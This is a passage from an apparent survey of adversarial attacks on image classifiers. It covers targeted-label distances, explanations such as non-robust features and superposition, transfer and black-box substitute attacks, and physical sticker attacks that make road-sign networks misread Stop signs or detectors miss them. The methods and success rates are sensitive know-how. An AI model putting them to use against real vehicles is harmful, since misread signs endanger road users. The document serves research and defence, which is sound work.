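The attack reached every target label. On average, the hardest label was about twice as far away as the easiest on MNIST, three times as far on CIFAR-10 and seven times as far on ImageNet. Images that the CIFAR-10 network had already mislabelled inflate its ratio. An earlier comparison of loss functions, on MNIST with the logit loss, gave the same order with a wider spread: 1.9, 3.5 and 6.0.

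Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 randomly chosen labels per ImageNet image, so the true hardest label is probably farther away than 2.22 and the true easiest nearer than 0.32. An unrelated label is farther from a photograph than a related one, but 2.22 is still a very small change for a photograph with 268,203 colour values.

The difference between targets is much larger when measured by the number of pixels changed. On ImageNet, the easiest label required changing 48 pixels on average, a random one 410, and the hardest 5,200, or about 6% of the image. An attacker who can change only a small area therefore has far less choice of label than one who can change the whole image slightly.

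Similarity still has some influence on which targets are hard. On MNIST, the worst case was turning a 7 into a 6, which took one of the few L2 perturbations that people could see. Carlini and Wagner do not report how similar the easiest and hardest classes generally were to the original. Their distances therefore show that some labels are much harder to reach than others, but not whether the labels' meanings explain the difference.

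Distant targets also need an attack that recalculates the gradient as it changes the image. Carlini and Wagner tried FGSM, which calculates the gradient only once, at many step sizes and counted a success if any of them produced the target. On MNIST it reached 42% of random targets and none of the hardest. The iterative version reached all the targets in both groups, and on ImageNet it reached 98% of the hardest. The gradient at the original image is evidently a poor guide to a distant label.

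An attacker can also target any unrelated label instead of a specific one. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups and prevents the attack from using a label in the original group. This rules out swapping one dog breed for another but allows whichever label in the other groups is easiest to reach. For a pedestrian, the equivalent would be to exclude labels for cyclists and other people and accept any other label.

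### Why an improbable label still gives a useful gradient

A targeted attack can make progress towards a label even when the network assigns it a very low probability. In the pedestrian example, "mailbox" has a probability of 0.006, so an untargeted attack gives it almost no weight. An attack that targets "mailbox" gives it a large weight, because the derivative of the targeted loss with respect to the target's logit is p(target) − 1. Here that is −0.994, close to the maximum possible magnitude of 1.

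Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, point out that training depends on the same gradients as targeted attacks. When a network in training confidently gives the wrong label, the loss must produce a strong gradient towards the right one, or the network would never learn from the mistake. A targeted attack treats its target label as the correct one. Because the order of the classes is arbitrary, the calculation is the same as for a photograph of a mailbox that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian.

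This explains why the attacker has a direction to follow, but not why the target is so close, since even with a strong signal at the logits the attacker might have to change the pixels a lot. The calculation also doesn't support Katzir and Elovici's further conclusion that nobody can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn. The value near −1 applies at the logits, and the signal may weaken considerably as it passes through every layer of the network to the pixels. Moreover, training needs gradients for the weights, and only while training lasts, whereas the attacker needs gradients for the pixels of the finished network.

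### Some labels attract more than their share

A few wrong labels turn up far more often than their similarity to the correct label would predict. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed a single perturbation that changed the labels of most ImageNet photographs. They hadn't chosen a target label, but the wrong labels were concentrated in a small number of classes. They suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a perturbation in a suitable direction moves many different photographs into the same region.

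A classifier can assign a label to images that have nothing to do with it. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, for example, labelled an entirely black image a 1 and an entirely white image an 8, before any attack. If a street-scene classifier similarly labelled a wide range of unrelated images "mailbox", attacks could often turn pedestrians into mailboxes, whether or not the two look alike. This is speculation about any particular network, but it is easy to test by attacking many photographs and counting the resulting labels.

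### Pedestrian or background

A pedestrian-or-background classifier can mislabel a pedestrian only as background, even if the same perturbation would have produced "mailbox" in a network with more classes. In an equivalent case, Szegedy and colleagues trained a car-or-not-car classifier on top of a network with about a billion weights, which had learned from unlabelled YouTube images. After barely visible changes to photographs of cars, the classifier no longer recognised them as cars. Because it had only two labels, the result does not show what the altered cars resembled.

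With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks should be equivalent, since avoiding "pedestrian" means reaching "background". The formulas show that both attacks move in the direction that closes the gap between the two logits. Their gradients differ only in size, because the untargeted one is multiplied by p(background) and the targeted one by p(pedestrian). FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so this difference normally has no effect.

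The choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack can matter when the network is almost certain. Katzir and Elovici trained a classifier on two MNIST digits with defensive distillation, which made its logits about 15 times as large as usual. Untargeted FGSM failed on most images because the probability of the wrong digit was so close to zero that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, but targeted FGSM worked. So if an untargeted attack fails on a very confident pedestrian-or-background classifier, a tester should try the same attack with "background" as the target before concluding that the classifier is robust.

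### Does the perturbation contain the target?

Distances and gradients explain which label appears, but not what the network is responding to. When a network relabels a pedestrian as a mailbox, the perturbation might contain a feature that distinguishes real mailboxes but is too faint for people to notice, or it might exploit an accident of the network's weights and have nothing to do with mailboxes.

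Looking at perturbations doesn't settle the question. Carlini and Wagner started from an entirely black image and computed the smallest change that would make their network classify it as each of the ten digits. An earlier attack had produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5, but their stronger attack produced no recognisable digits. Much less than a visible digit was enough to change the classification, and the more efficient attack left out the unnecessary parts.

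Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, object that a perturbation computed for one image is a poor guide to what a network has learned, because it also depends on the details of that image. They instead computed each perturbation for a whole class. One such perturbation made ResNet-50 label photographs of ostriches as German shepherds, while a constraint in the attack limited its effect on other classes, such as jellyfish. These perturbations contained more regular patterns than single-image ones, and further processing produced shapes that people could associate with the target class.

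This is evidence that at least some perturbations contain features of the target. But the clearest pictures came from a modified attack that started from a seed image and concentrated the perturbation on areas that strongly activated the network's deeper layers. Akhtar and colleagues argue that the shapes come from the network, because the processing uses only the network's responses. The processing could still have made the shapes much more prominent than they are in an ordinary attack.

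### The experiment with wrong labels

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues devised a test that doesn't rely on human eyes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they asked whether a new network could learn to recognise ordinary objects from perturbations alone. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary network on the training images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random and compute a small perturbation that makes the network output that class.
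3. Relabel the altered image as the target class. A photograph that still looks like a dog may now have the label "ship".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with random labels. A network that learned only from the visible objects should score about 10%, the same as guessing. The network trained on this set scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original images and labels.

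In a stricter second version, Ilyas and colleagues shifted every class to the next one on the list instead of choosing targets at random, so all the dogs were labelled "frog" and all the frogs "horse". A network that relied on the visible objects would learn to call dogs frogs and get every ordinary test photograph wrong, but the new network got 43.7% of them right. This version also answers the worry that the perturbations had added faint but visible traces of the target, because any such traces would have had to compete with a clearly visible dog that pointed to the wrong answer.

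Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns responsible "non-robust features". For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so it tends to point to the correct class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker applies the worst small perturbation to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not robustly useful.

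On this account, photographs of mailboxes may share a faint pattern, perhaps a texture, that helps to identify them. Training rewards the network for using any pattern that improves its predictions, whether or not people can see it. The attack adds the mailbox pattern to a photograph of a pedestrian, and the network responds to it as it did in training. The attack can produce an unrelated label because every class has such patterns, and adding a faint one takes only a small change, however different the objects look.

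The experiment shows that ordinary perturbations, taken together, contain information about their targets. It doesn't show how much any single perturbation contains, because the new network learned from tens of thousands of them. Given the gap between 63.3% and 95.3%, some perturbations may also work partly or entirely in some other way.

### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran produced perturbations of that other kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, a reply from the same year. He modified the attack to move one network towards the target while avoiding changes that also affected other networks trained for the same task. The resulting perturbations fooled the network they were made for but not the others. A new network trained on the altered images and their new labels learned little or nothing that helped it classify ordinary photographs.

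In a separate test, Nakkiran built an artificial task with no non-robust features to learn. A network that overfitted a small, noisy training set still became vulnerable to small perturbations. "Bug" seems a fair word in both cases, because the wrong label came from a quirk of one network rather than any pattern in the data.

A perturbation can therefore change a pedestrian's label to "mailbox" without containing anything typical of mailboxes. The network's weights happen to make the mailbox logit rise quickly in some direction, as in the invented example at the start, and the attacker finds that direction.

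The two results are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability. They found these features with a standard attack, whereas Nakkiran had to change the attack to filter them out. This suggests that the features contribute substantially to ordinary perturbations, but it doesn't show how much they contribute for any one image.

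### Are the features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). Ilyas and colleagues had judged a pattern useful if it helps a network predict labels. Li and colleagues asked whether the same patterns also help networks that learn from images in other ways, such as by matching two altered copies of one photograph or filling in hidden parts of an image. A real property of mailboxes should be useful for these tasks too.

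The non-robust features lost much of their usefulness in this test, more than the robust ones did. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts, which work for networks trained to predict labels but capture little about the objects themselves.

When a perturbation causes a classifier to label a pedestrian "mailbox", it may contain a pattern that predicts that label in a certain dataset, under a certain kind of training, but isn't a property of mailboxes in general. We should describe the new label accordingly. The distinction makes little difference to the attacker, because road-sign and pedestrian classifiers usually learn by predicting labels, so the pattern would still work against them.

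### Features that share directions

Two papers from 2025 examine whether the cause is the way networks store features. A layer with 500 units can represent far more than 500 features if each feature corresponds to a combination of units instead of a single one. Researchers call this superposition. The combinations can't all be independent, so some overlap, and raising one feature also slightly raises or lowers others.

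Suppose the mailbox logit depends on one direction in such a layer, and 50 unrelated features each overlap with that direction by 0.1 (the cosine of the angle between them). A perturbation that raises each feature by 0.2 raises the mailbox reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, even though no mailbox feature is present. If the features were all perpendicular to the mailbox direction, the reading wouldn't change. Small changes to many features add up inside the network in the same way as small changes to many pixels.

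Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, mainly used toy networks to test whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. When they changed the amount of superposition, robustness changed with it, and when they trained the networks to resist attacks, superposition decreased. Training the image classifier ResNet18 to resist attacks also reduced its superposition. But they did not report changing the superposition in ResNet18 and measuring its robustness, which would show whether superposition causes vulnerability there. Training against attacks could reduce superposition as a side effect while making the network robust for some other reason.

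Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In artificial tasks where they controlled how features overlapped, superposition was enough to create adversarial examples, and the arrangement of the features predicted the pattern of the attacks. They also found signs of the same mechanism in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images.

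Superposition would most directly explain a truly unrelated label. "Mailbox" would be easy to reach because its features overlap with others that an attacker can alter through small changes to a photograph of a pedestrian. The perturbation would not need to contain a mailbox pattern, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests that it would. If superposition is the cause, researchers should be able to measure the overlaps in a trained network and predict which unrelated labels will be easiest to reach before running any attack. Toy networks and a ten-class photograph dataset are much simpler than the setting of a street-scene classifier, so checking such predictions for pedestrians would test the theory much more strongly.

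## Does the attacker need the weights of the network under attack?

All the attacks so far use the network's weights, which a carmaker normally keeps secret. White-box results still matter to the carmaker because they describe the worst case. Whether a perturbation fools a network doesn't depend on whether the attacker knew the weights, so an ideal white-box search would find anything an outsider could find within the same limit. Secrecy can also fail, because someone may leak the weights or the carmaker may have started from a network that anyone can download.

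An outsider can also attack a surrogate, a different network whose weights they have, and then try the altered image on the target network. If the target network also mislabels it, the perturbation has transferred.

### How often perturbations transfer

Szegedy and colleagues tested this with six MNIST classifiers. Three were linear, with a weak, medium or strong penalty on large weights. Two had two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and the last used an autoencoder, a layer that had first learned to reconstruct the digits. For each network, they computed perturbations just large enough to make it mislabel every training image, then fed the altered images to the other five. The table shows the percentage that each network mislabelled.

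| Images altered to fool | Average change | Linear, weak | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100 units | 200 units | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
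| 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| No network (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Transfer rates range from 2% to 87.1%. Images altered to fool the 200-unit network also fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, but the rate in the other direction was only 6.6%. Some of the errors counted as transfer would have happened anyway. The linear classifier with the strong penalty already mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered images, so most of its error rates on altered images show almost no effect. The size of the change also differs between sets of altered images, and the two sets with the largest changes have most of the high rates.

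In a second experiment, larger perturbations transferred much better between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images in half and trained two networks of the same design, one on each half. The smallest perturbations that fooled one network made the other mislabel only 5.9% or 8.2% of the test images, depending on which network the perturbations were computed for. When the researchers scaled the perturbations up from about 0.06 to 0.1, those figures rose to 43% and 27%, while random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3%. A likely reason is that a minimal perturbation stops just past the first network's decision boundary, and the second network's boundary is often a little farther on. Attackers who want their perturbations to transfer therefore tend to use the largest size allowed.

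### Why networks agree on the wrong label

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to attack a deep maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They then gave the same images to a softmax regression, a linear classifier with ten classes. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. They would have agreed about 11% of the time if the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. The two models agreed on 54.6% of all the images that the maxout network mislabelled, including those that the linear classifier got right.

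Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks learn similar weights. In their account, networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and this classifier's weights stay roughly the same even when the training images change. A perturbation that raises the score for "8" in one network would then also raise it in the others.

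The agreement could have a simpler cause, though, because untargeted attacks usually produce a class that resembles the right one. Two networks with quite different weights might both read a perturbed 4 as a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, which is highly nonlinear and responds to how close an image is to particular points. It agreed with the maxout network on only 54.3% of the images that both got wrong. This lower figure supports the researchers' explanation, but it is still about five times what evenly spread errors would give. The radial basis function network also gave the same label as the softmax regression 53.6% of the time, and the researchers conclude from this that its behaviour is partly linear. Resemblance between classes could explain some of this agreement too, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that similar weights don't explain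 every shared mistake.

Evidence from larger networks gives less support to the explanation that perturbations transfer because networks learn similar weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations computed on one network fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the photographs. Yet the networks' input gradients were almost at right angles, which is hard to reconcile with similar weights.

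Even a very weak alignment between the perturbation and the second network's gradient could be enough to change the label, because the perturbations were large. Their root-mean-square change was about 23 of the 255 steps, which for a 224×224 colour image is an L2 length of about 35. If the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient is only 0.03, the image still moves by about 1 in the gradient's direction. DeepFool's average distance to the nearest wrong label on ImageNet was 0.91.

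To compare the decision boundaries of five networks, Liu and colleagues took a flat slice through the space of images around one photograph and plotted the label that each network gave at every point. The edges of the region with the correct label lined up well across the networks, so a change that moved the photograph out of that region for one network usually did so for the others.

### Training a copy of the target

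An attacker with no suitable surrogate can train one, using the target itself to label the training images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, call such a copy a substitute. Their attack needs only the target's labels, not its probabilities:

1. Collect a small set of images of the right kind. For road signs, Papernot and colleagues used 500 or 1,000 images from the GTSRB test set.
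2. Send each image to the target and record the label it returns.
3. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel value a fixed step in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the recorded label. This doubles the set and adds images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The road-sign attack used six rounds.
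6. Attack the finished substitute with FGSM and send the altered images to the target.

The researchers trained the road-sign target network themselves on 35,000 GTSRB images. At ε = 0.3, the substitutes misclassified about 99% of the altered images, and the target misclassified 64.2% to 69.0%. The researchers had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, so this ε is probably much less than 0.3 of the range from black to white.

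The substitutes were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 60% and 71%, yet perturbations computed on the least accurate one transferred as well as those from the others, or better. A substitute evidently doesn't have to classify signs accurately, as long as its decision boundaries lie near the target's. Architecture made some difference in tests on MNIST. At ε = 0.4, perturbations from a substitute with the target's own architecture fooled the target on 76% of images, while those from eight other architectures fooled it on between 43% and 66%.

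The attack requires many queries. By the researchers' formula, an attack that starts with 1,000 images and doubles the set six times needs 64,000 labels, more than the number of images that trained the target. They later reduced the number of queries by extending only a random sample of the images in each round. For an attack on MNIST with ten rounds, this cut the number from 102,400 to 3,600.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier whose design they did not know, which the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online. The classifier mislabelled 84.2% of the altered digits when the attack started from 150 MNIST images, and 78.7% when it started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Researchers still use the approach. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), for example, trains a small ResNet-18 to imitate the target network and attacks the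 copy. Its targets are a larger ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate.

Other black-box attacks use no surrogate and instead query the target to work out how to change each image. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the input gradient by raising each pixel value slightly in turn and recording how the scores change. For a 32×32 colour image, one gradient takes 3,072 queries plus one for the original image, and a ten-step attack takes more than 30,000, although estimating the gradient from random directions can reduce the number. If the target returns only labels, the attacker has to locate the decision boundary by trying many altered images. Both methods need repeated access to the target for every new image, whereas a transfer attack needs no access while the attacker computes the perturbation, and substitute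 training needs it only while the attacker builds the copy.

### Choosing the label is harder

Liu and colleagues also assigned each photograph an unrelated target label. The perturbations always produced that label on the network they were computed for, but the other networks gave it to only 0% to 4% of the images. Allowing larger perturbations didn't raise that rate.

Their slices through image space suggest why untargeted perturbations transfer between networks more readily than targeted ones. An untargeted perturbation only has to leave the region with the correct label, and the edges of that region roughly coincide across networks. A targeted one has to reach the region with the attacker's chosen label, in a network the attacker can't inspect. Farther from the photograph, the networks disagreed about the labels, even among three versions of the same ResNet design. No network used more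 than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere in the slice, so most possible target labels were absent from it.

Attacking several surrogates at once makes targeted transfer much more likely. With four networks, Liu and colleagues minimised

−ln[¼ · (p1(t) + p2(t) + p3(t) + p4(t))]

where p1(t) is the probability that the first network gives the target label t. A change that exploits a quirk of one network lowers this loss only a little, so the search favours changes that work on several. On a fifth network that played no part in the attack, the target label now appeared for 11% to 46% of the images. The changes were also larger, at about 30 steps instead of 23, but larger changes alone hadn't helped before, so the extra networks probably account for most of the gain.

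The attack worked better when some surrogates were similar to the network under attack. When the fifth network was a ResNet, two of the surrogates were also ResNets, and the success rate was 38% to 46%. It was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, neither of which had a similar network among the surrogates. Because the attack averages the surrogates' probabilities, its loss can be low even when one surrogate gives the target label a low probability. For example, the loss is low if three surrogates give the label probabilities of 0.97, 0.9 and 0.9 and the fourth gives it only 0.1. The attack did miss the target label on some of its surrogates.

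Liu and colleagues then sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose network and training data they didn't know. They judged that 18% of the images made with four surrogates received labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. Many more received labels unrelated to the original photograph: 76% of those made with four surrogates and 57% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

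### Transfer rates in 2026

Attacks designed for transfer have improved greatly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested dozens of them under the same conditions, on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with an L∞ limit of 16/255. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each network mislabelled when the surrogate was ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other networks are convolutional.

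| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative method with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

The basic iterative method was about twice as effective as FGSM on the surrogate but less effective on every other network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated steps exploit details of the surrogate that other networks don't share. Momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients at each step, reduces overfitting. OPS reduces it much more by combining gradients from many randomly transformed versions of the image, so the perturbation depends less on how one network responds to one exact set of pixels. OPS had the highest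 average of the untargeted attacks in the comparison. It even beat the attacks that used four convolutional surrogates at once, the best of which fooled ViT on 53.7% of images.

These rates are for a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the common 8/255, and perturbations of that size can be faintly visible. The networks under attack are standard designs from 2021 or earlier that classify general photographs, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on the network in a commercial car.

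Other recent results show high transfer between quite different designs. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the compressed codes of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. It reports 71.3% transfer from ResNet-50 to the transformer ViT-B/16, 21.8 points above the best attack it was compared with. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found 91.1% to 93.4% transfer between every pair of vision transformers. Between convolutional networks, the rate depended on which one was the surrogate, as Szegedy and colleagues had also found.

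Targeted transfer is still less reliable than untargeted transfer, but it is no longer rare. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack called L2T, which learns which image transformations to use at each iteration, ran for 300 iterations on ResNet-50 and produced the chosen label on 41.5% of images for ViT, 84.3% for Swin and 80.5% for VGG-16. Liu and colleagues got at most 4% from a single surrogate. They used different networks and photographs, but their changes were also larger, averaging 23 intensity levels, while L2T changed no pixel value by more than 16. OPS, which is strong without a target, produced the chosen label on only 13.0% of images for ViT, so a high untargeted rate is a poor guide to whether an attacker can choose the other network's output.

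## Do the attacks work on real road signs?

The attacks described so far all produce an image file that goes straight into a network. Someone at the roadside can't supply that file, but they can alter the sign or put something near it before the car's camera takes the image.

### What the attacker gives up

Eykholt and colleagues list what changes when an attack moves from a digital image to a real sign. A digital attack can alter every pixel, including the sky and trees around the sign. A physical attacker can't alter the background, which also shifts as the car approaches. Distance and angle change from one video frame to the next, so one fixed pattern has to work in many images. Light varies, and dirt may cover part of the sign or the lens. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and they get others slightly wrong.

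The camera may also not record very faint changes. The Stop signs in these tests were 76 cm wide. If such a sign is 32 pixels across in the image, each pixel averages the light from a patch about 2.4 cm wide. At 6 pixels across, the size of the smallest signs in the LISA dataset, each patch is nearly 13 cm wide. Any finer detail blurs into its surroundings, so a pattern computed pixel by pixel for a close-up can vanish when the car is farther away.

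### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether small perturbations still work after an image is printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed the altered and original versions on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light. Software then used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photographs and cut out the individual pictures.

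They report a "destruction rate", the share of images labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it that the network labels correctly again in the photograph. A high rate is bad for the attacker. Each figure below comes from 102 randomly chosen images, only some of which met both conditions. Values of ε are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
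| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

The attack that caused the most errors on image files caused the fewest once the images were printed and photographed. At ε = 16, repeated steps towards the least likely class left the network correct on only 1% of the files, while FGSM left it correct on 36%. In the photographs, the network was correct on 60% of the least-likely-class images and 36% of the FGSM images. Some of these errors were not caused by the attacks, since the network was correct on only 71% and 80% of the photographed originals in the two tests.

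Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtler adjustments, which printing and photography tend to destroy. Similarly, the basic iterative method transfers poorly to other networks because its perturbations overfit the network used to compute them.

Printing only the images that the network mislabels most confidently does not always make an attack more likely to survive being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with images that the network mislabelled with a probability of at least 80%. At ε = 16, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for FGSM but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method.

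To find out which part of the process undoes the attacks, they applied simpler changes to 1,000 image files attacked at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks.

Some of the test conditions made the attack easier. The pictures lay flat, the camera pointed almost straight at them, and each printout included the background as well as the object. But Kurakin and colleagues had not adapted the perturbations for the camera. An attack that accounts for printing and viewpoint when computing them should do better.

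### One pattern for many views

Eykholt and colleagues designed such an attack, Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for one pattern δ that makes a classifier give a sign the target label t in many different images:

minimise λ·‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over views i of L(x(i) + T(i)(M·δ), t)

Each x(i) is a view of the sign. Some views are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are simulated by cropping, brightening or distorting an image. T(i) moves and turns the pattern to match the sign's position in that view, and L is the loss for the target label. The mask M is a grid with ones where the pattern may appear and zeros everywhere else, which keeps the pattern on the sign's surface. The constant λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes, similar to c in the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues.

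Averaging the loss favours patterns that work reasonably well from every view over patterns that work perfectly from only one, because any view in which the target remains improbable adds heavily to the total. With two views, for example, a pattern that gives the target a probability of 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other has an average loss of 2.3, while a pattern that gives it 0.5 in both has an average loss of 0.69.

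The non-printability score (NPS) keeps the search away from colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products across the pattern. If the printer had only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a very light grey of 0.9 would score 0.09, and pure white would score zero because the printer can match it exactly.

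A related technique, expectation over transformation, also averages over views but simulates all of them. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they thought simulations might miss some physical effects.

### The Stop sign that became Speed Limit 45

Eykholt and colleagues tested the patterns in two stages. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. In the percentages below, an attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target label.

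| Altered sign | Network | Target label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, full-size poster with subtle changes | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Stop, black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Right Turn, poster with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |
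| Stop, black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The 100% success rate for the black and white stickers comes from just 15 viewing positions, and some of the margins were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave Speed Limit 45 a probability of 37% and Stop 31%. The graffiti stickers failed from five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. The network misclassified the Right Turn sign every time, but its top label had a probability of only 13% to 52%.

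The stickers are plainly visible. A black or white patch can change a pixel value by most of its range, far more than the L∞ limits used in earlier sections allow. The perturbation is small only in that it covers part of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues rely on people mistaking it for ordinary vandalism, which drivers often see and ignore.

The results also depend on LISA-CNN, a classifier that the researchers built themselves. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the LISA subset used for it had 4,597 images, including only 141 of Speed Limit 45. LISA-CNN was also the easiest to fool of the designs that Pavlitska and colleagues compared.

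Cropping also affects the results. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image by hand so that the altered signs lined up with the clean ones used in the attack. With a partly random crop that still contained most of the sign, the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, and any label other than Stop could be dangerous for a car approaching a junction.

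*DARTS* introduced attacks that alter an image unrelated to the training data, such as a logo, so that a classifier labels it as a traffic sign. It also used lenticular printing, which shows different pictures from different angles, so a driver may see one sign while a camera at another height records a different one. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* looks for stickers that work on any sign instead of computing a new pattern for each. It tested them on Street View images rather than physical signs, so its results are weaker evidence about real roads than those of a drive-by test.

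*The Outline of Deception* (2025) moves the pattern to the edge of the sign, because drivers tend to look at the digits or arrows in the middle. The researchers attacked four sign-recognition designs with full access to the weights, checked whether the patterns transferred between them, and photographed printed versions from several distances and angles. If patterns at the edge work as well as patterns across the middle, a classifier could misread a sign that is still legible to people, and defenders could no longer count on a damaged-looking symbol as a warning.

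### The dispute over detectors

The first version of RP2 attacked only classifiers of cropped signs, and Evtimov and colleagues left detectors to future work.

In *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the RP2 signs through two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both still found the Stop signs. They argued that cropping and resizing remove much of the variation in distance and angle before the image reaches the classifier. A detector has to find its own boxes in the scene, and their placement varies, which should make a pattern that fools it much harder to design.

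The RP2 team replied with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which adapted the attack to detectors. They computed patterns against YOLO v2, which finds and labels objects in a single pass. They also changed the goal, counting a frame as a success if the detector returned no Stop sign.

| Pattern | Indoor frames without a Stop sign detected | Outdoor frames without a Stop sign detected |
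|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| Two rectangular stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |

They also made a patch that caused YOLO v2 to detect Stop signs where there were none.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and tried to make it output a wrong label that they had chosen. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second labels each region and adjusts its box. One sign can fall inside many proposed regions of different sizes and shapes, so the detector may still report a Stop sign if the attack fools the second stage on only some of them.

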